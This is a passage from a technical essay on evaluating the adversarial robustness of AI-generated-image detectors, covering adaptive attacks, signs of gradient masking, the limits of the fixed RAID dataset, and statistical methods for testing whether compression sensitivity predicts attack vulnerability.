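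A standard suite is only a minimum, as Croce and Hein acknowledge. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) weakened all 13 defences they examined, although nearly all had already been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. One common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have worked on every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

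Organisers should therefore run a standard suite on every detector, then invite people to design attacks for the detectors that seem robust. RobustBench, a leaderboard for classifiers, already allows for such attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that it covers more than 120 defences and lists each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known robust accuracy. If a detector benchmark did the same, a detector's published score could fall when someone found a better attack.

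#### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the detector's parameters succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't succeed every time.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack finds none.
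- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

RAID has an example of the second sign. At a budget of 32/255, white-box PGD lowered the AUROC of Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector to 0.07, while perturbations computed on Chen and colleagues' CLIP-based detector lowered it to 0.01. The white-box attack's failure to find stronger perturbations made little difference here, because both results are close to zero. At a budget of 1/255 or 2/255, the same failure could give a detector too high a rank.

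The absence of these signs doesn't prove that an attack worked. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers have begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it doesn't cover every case. Masked gradients can also distort measurements of the smallest successful perturbation. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) found that they inflate the estimates from CLEVER, a method designed to measure that perturbation without relying on a particular attack.

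The benchmark's transformation tests offer another check on its adversarial scores. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that only masked gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, on photographs with added Gaussian noise, and none improved accuracy. If a change to a detector seems to make it much harder to attack but doesn't help it with noise, testers should suspect that the attack is too weak. This isn't proof, because a network can resist small perturbations and still do badly in heavy noise, as Ford and colleagues found with one network adversarially trained on handwritten digits.

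### What a fixed dataset can show

RAID lets anyone test a detector in under an hour without computing an attack. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend it as a one-directional test. A detector that fails on RAID isn't robust, but one that does well may still be vulnerable.

The asymmetry follows from the definition of adversarial robustness, which requires that no perturbation within the budget succeeds. At 8/255, each of the 196,608 values in one of RAID's images can change by any whole number from −8 to 8. The number of possible perturbations has about 242,000 digits. RAID contains three perturbations per image at that budget, none of them computed on the new detector.

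A failure shows weakness only at the perturbation budget tested. A detector that fails at 16/255 or 32/255, the budgets Eddoubi and colleagues recommend, might still withstand every change of 1/255.

A fixed dataset also becomes less informative over time:

- **New generators appear.** RAID's images come from four generators, the newest from 2023, and a detector's results on them may not carry over to current ones.
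- **Detectors change.** Perturbations transfer best to detectors that resemble the surrogates. As developers adopt other networks, scores on RAID could rise without any detector becoming harder to attack.
- **Developers can train on the images.** As with Serrano and colleagues' face-manipulation detectors, the resistance that a detector gains this way may not extend to other datasets.

The method for making the dataset should stay useful after its images become outdated. When Eddoubi and colleagues applied it to 11 more generators, with 200 images from each, the seven detectors' AUROC fell by 40% to 97% at 16/255. They plan to release updated versions of RAID. Each version should have its own leaderboard, because scores on newer and older perturbations aren't comparable.

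### Does sensitivity to processing predict vulnerability to attack?

With enough detectors, the grid can show whether those that do worse after compression also tend to do worse under attack. Mavali and colleagues tested four detectors, which is too few to settle this.

Testers should choose which pair of scores to correlate before they see any results. The full version of the grid offers 36 pairs, from three levels of processing, three attacks and four budgets. Even if the two kinds of robustness were unrelated, about two of the 36 correlations would pass a 5% significance test by chance. A good choice would be the detection rate after medium processing and the median smallest budget under white-box attack. The median avoids the floor at large budgets, and a white-box result doesn't depend on how closely the detector resembles a surrogate.

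The test must also allow for differences in overall quality. A detector that works well on unaltered images will probably do better than others in both tests, which creates a correlation even if compression reveals nothing specific about attacks. Let $r_{TA}$ be the correlation between the transformation and attack scores, and let $r_{TC}$ and $r_{AC}$ be their correlations with the score on clean images. The partial correlation removes the part that clean performance explains:

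$$r_{TA \cdot C} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TC}\,r_{AC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TC}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}}.$$

If $r_{TA}$ is 0.5 and the other two correlations are 0.6, the partial correlation is only 0.22.

#### How many detectors are enough?

The usual way to calculate the uncertainty of a correlation $r$ across $n$ detectors is Fisher's transformation:

1. Convert $r$ to $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$. For $r = 0.5$, this gives 0.549.
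2. Calculate the standard error, $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For 30 detectors, it is 0.192.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.172 and 0.926.
4. Convert both values back to correlations, which gives 0.17 and 0.73.

A measured correlation of 0.5 across 30 detectors is therefore compatible with anything from a weak to a strong relationship. With 12 detectors, as in the small version of the grid, the interval would run from −0.10 to 0.83, which includes zero. With 100, it would run from 0.34 to 0.63.

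These correlations are easier to judge as predictions. Suppose someone picks two detectors at random and guesses that the one with the better compression score is also harder to attack. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the guess is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. For a correlation of 0.5, that is 67%. With 30 detectors, the interval around that figure runs from 55% to 76%, and even 76% is too low for a compression test to replace an attack.

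#### Detectors that share a network

The interval assumes that the detectors are independent, but many share a backbone. Ten detectors built on CLIP may share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated designs. If families contain $m$ detectors each, a rough estimate of the equivalent number of independent detectors is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_T\,\rho_A},$$

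where $\rho_T$ and $\rho_A$ measure how strongly scores within a family resemble each other in the transformation and attack tests. For three families of ten, with both values at 0.5, the 30 detectors are worth about nine independent ones. The interval around a correlation of 0.5 then widens to roughly −0.2 to 0.9.

Adding new families would therefore help more than adding further CLIP-based detectors. Testers can also look for the relationship within each family by shuffling the attack scores among its detectors thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled scores produce a correlation as high as the real one. Every shuffle preserves the differences between families, so those differences can't create a false result.

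A correlation between the two weaknesses wouldn't show that fixing one also fixes the other. To test that, researchers would have to train the same detector with and without compressed images, then compare the smallest adversarial changes that fool each version.
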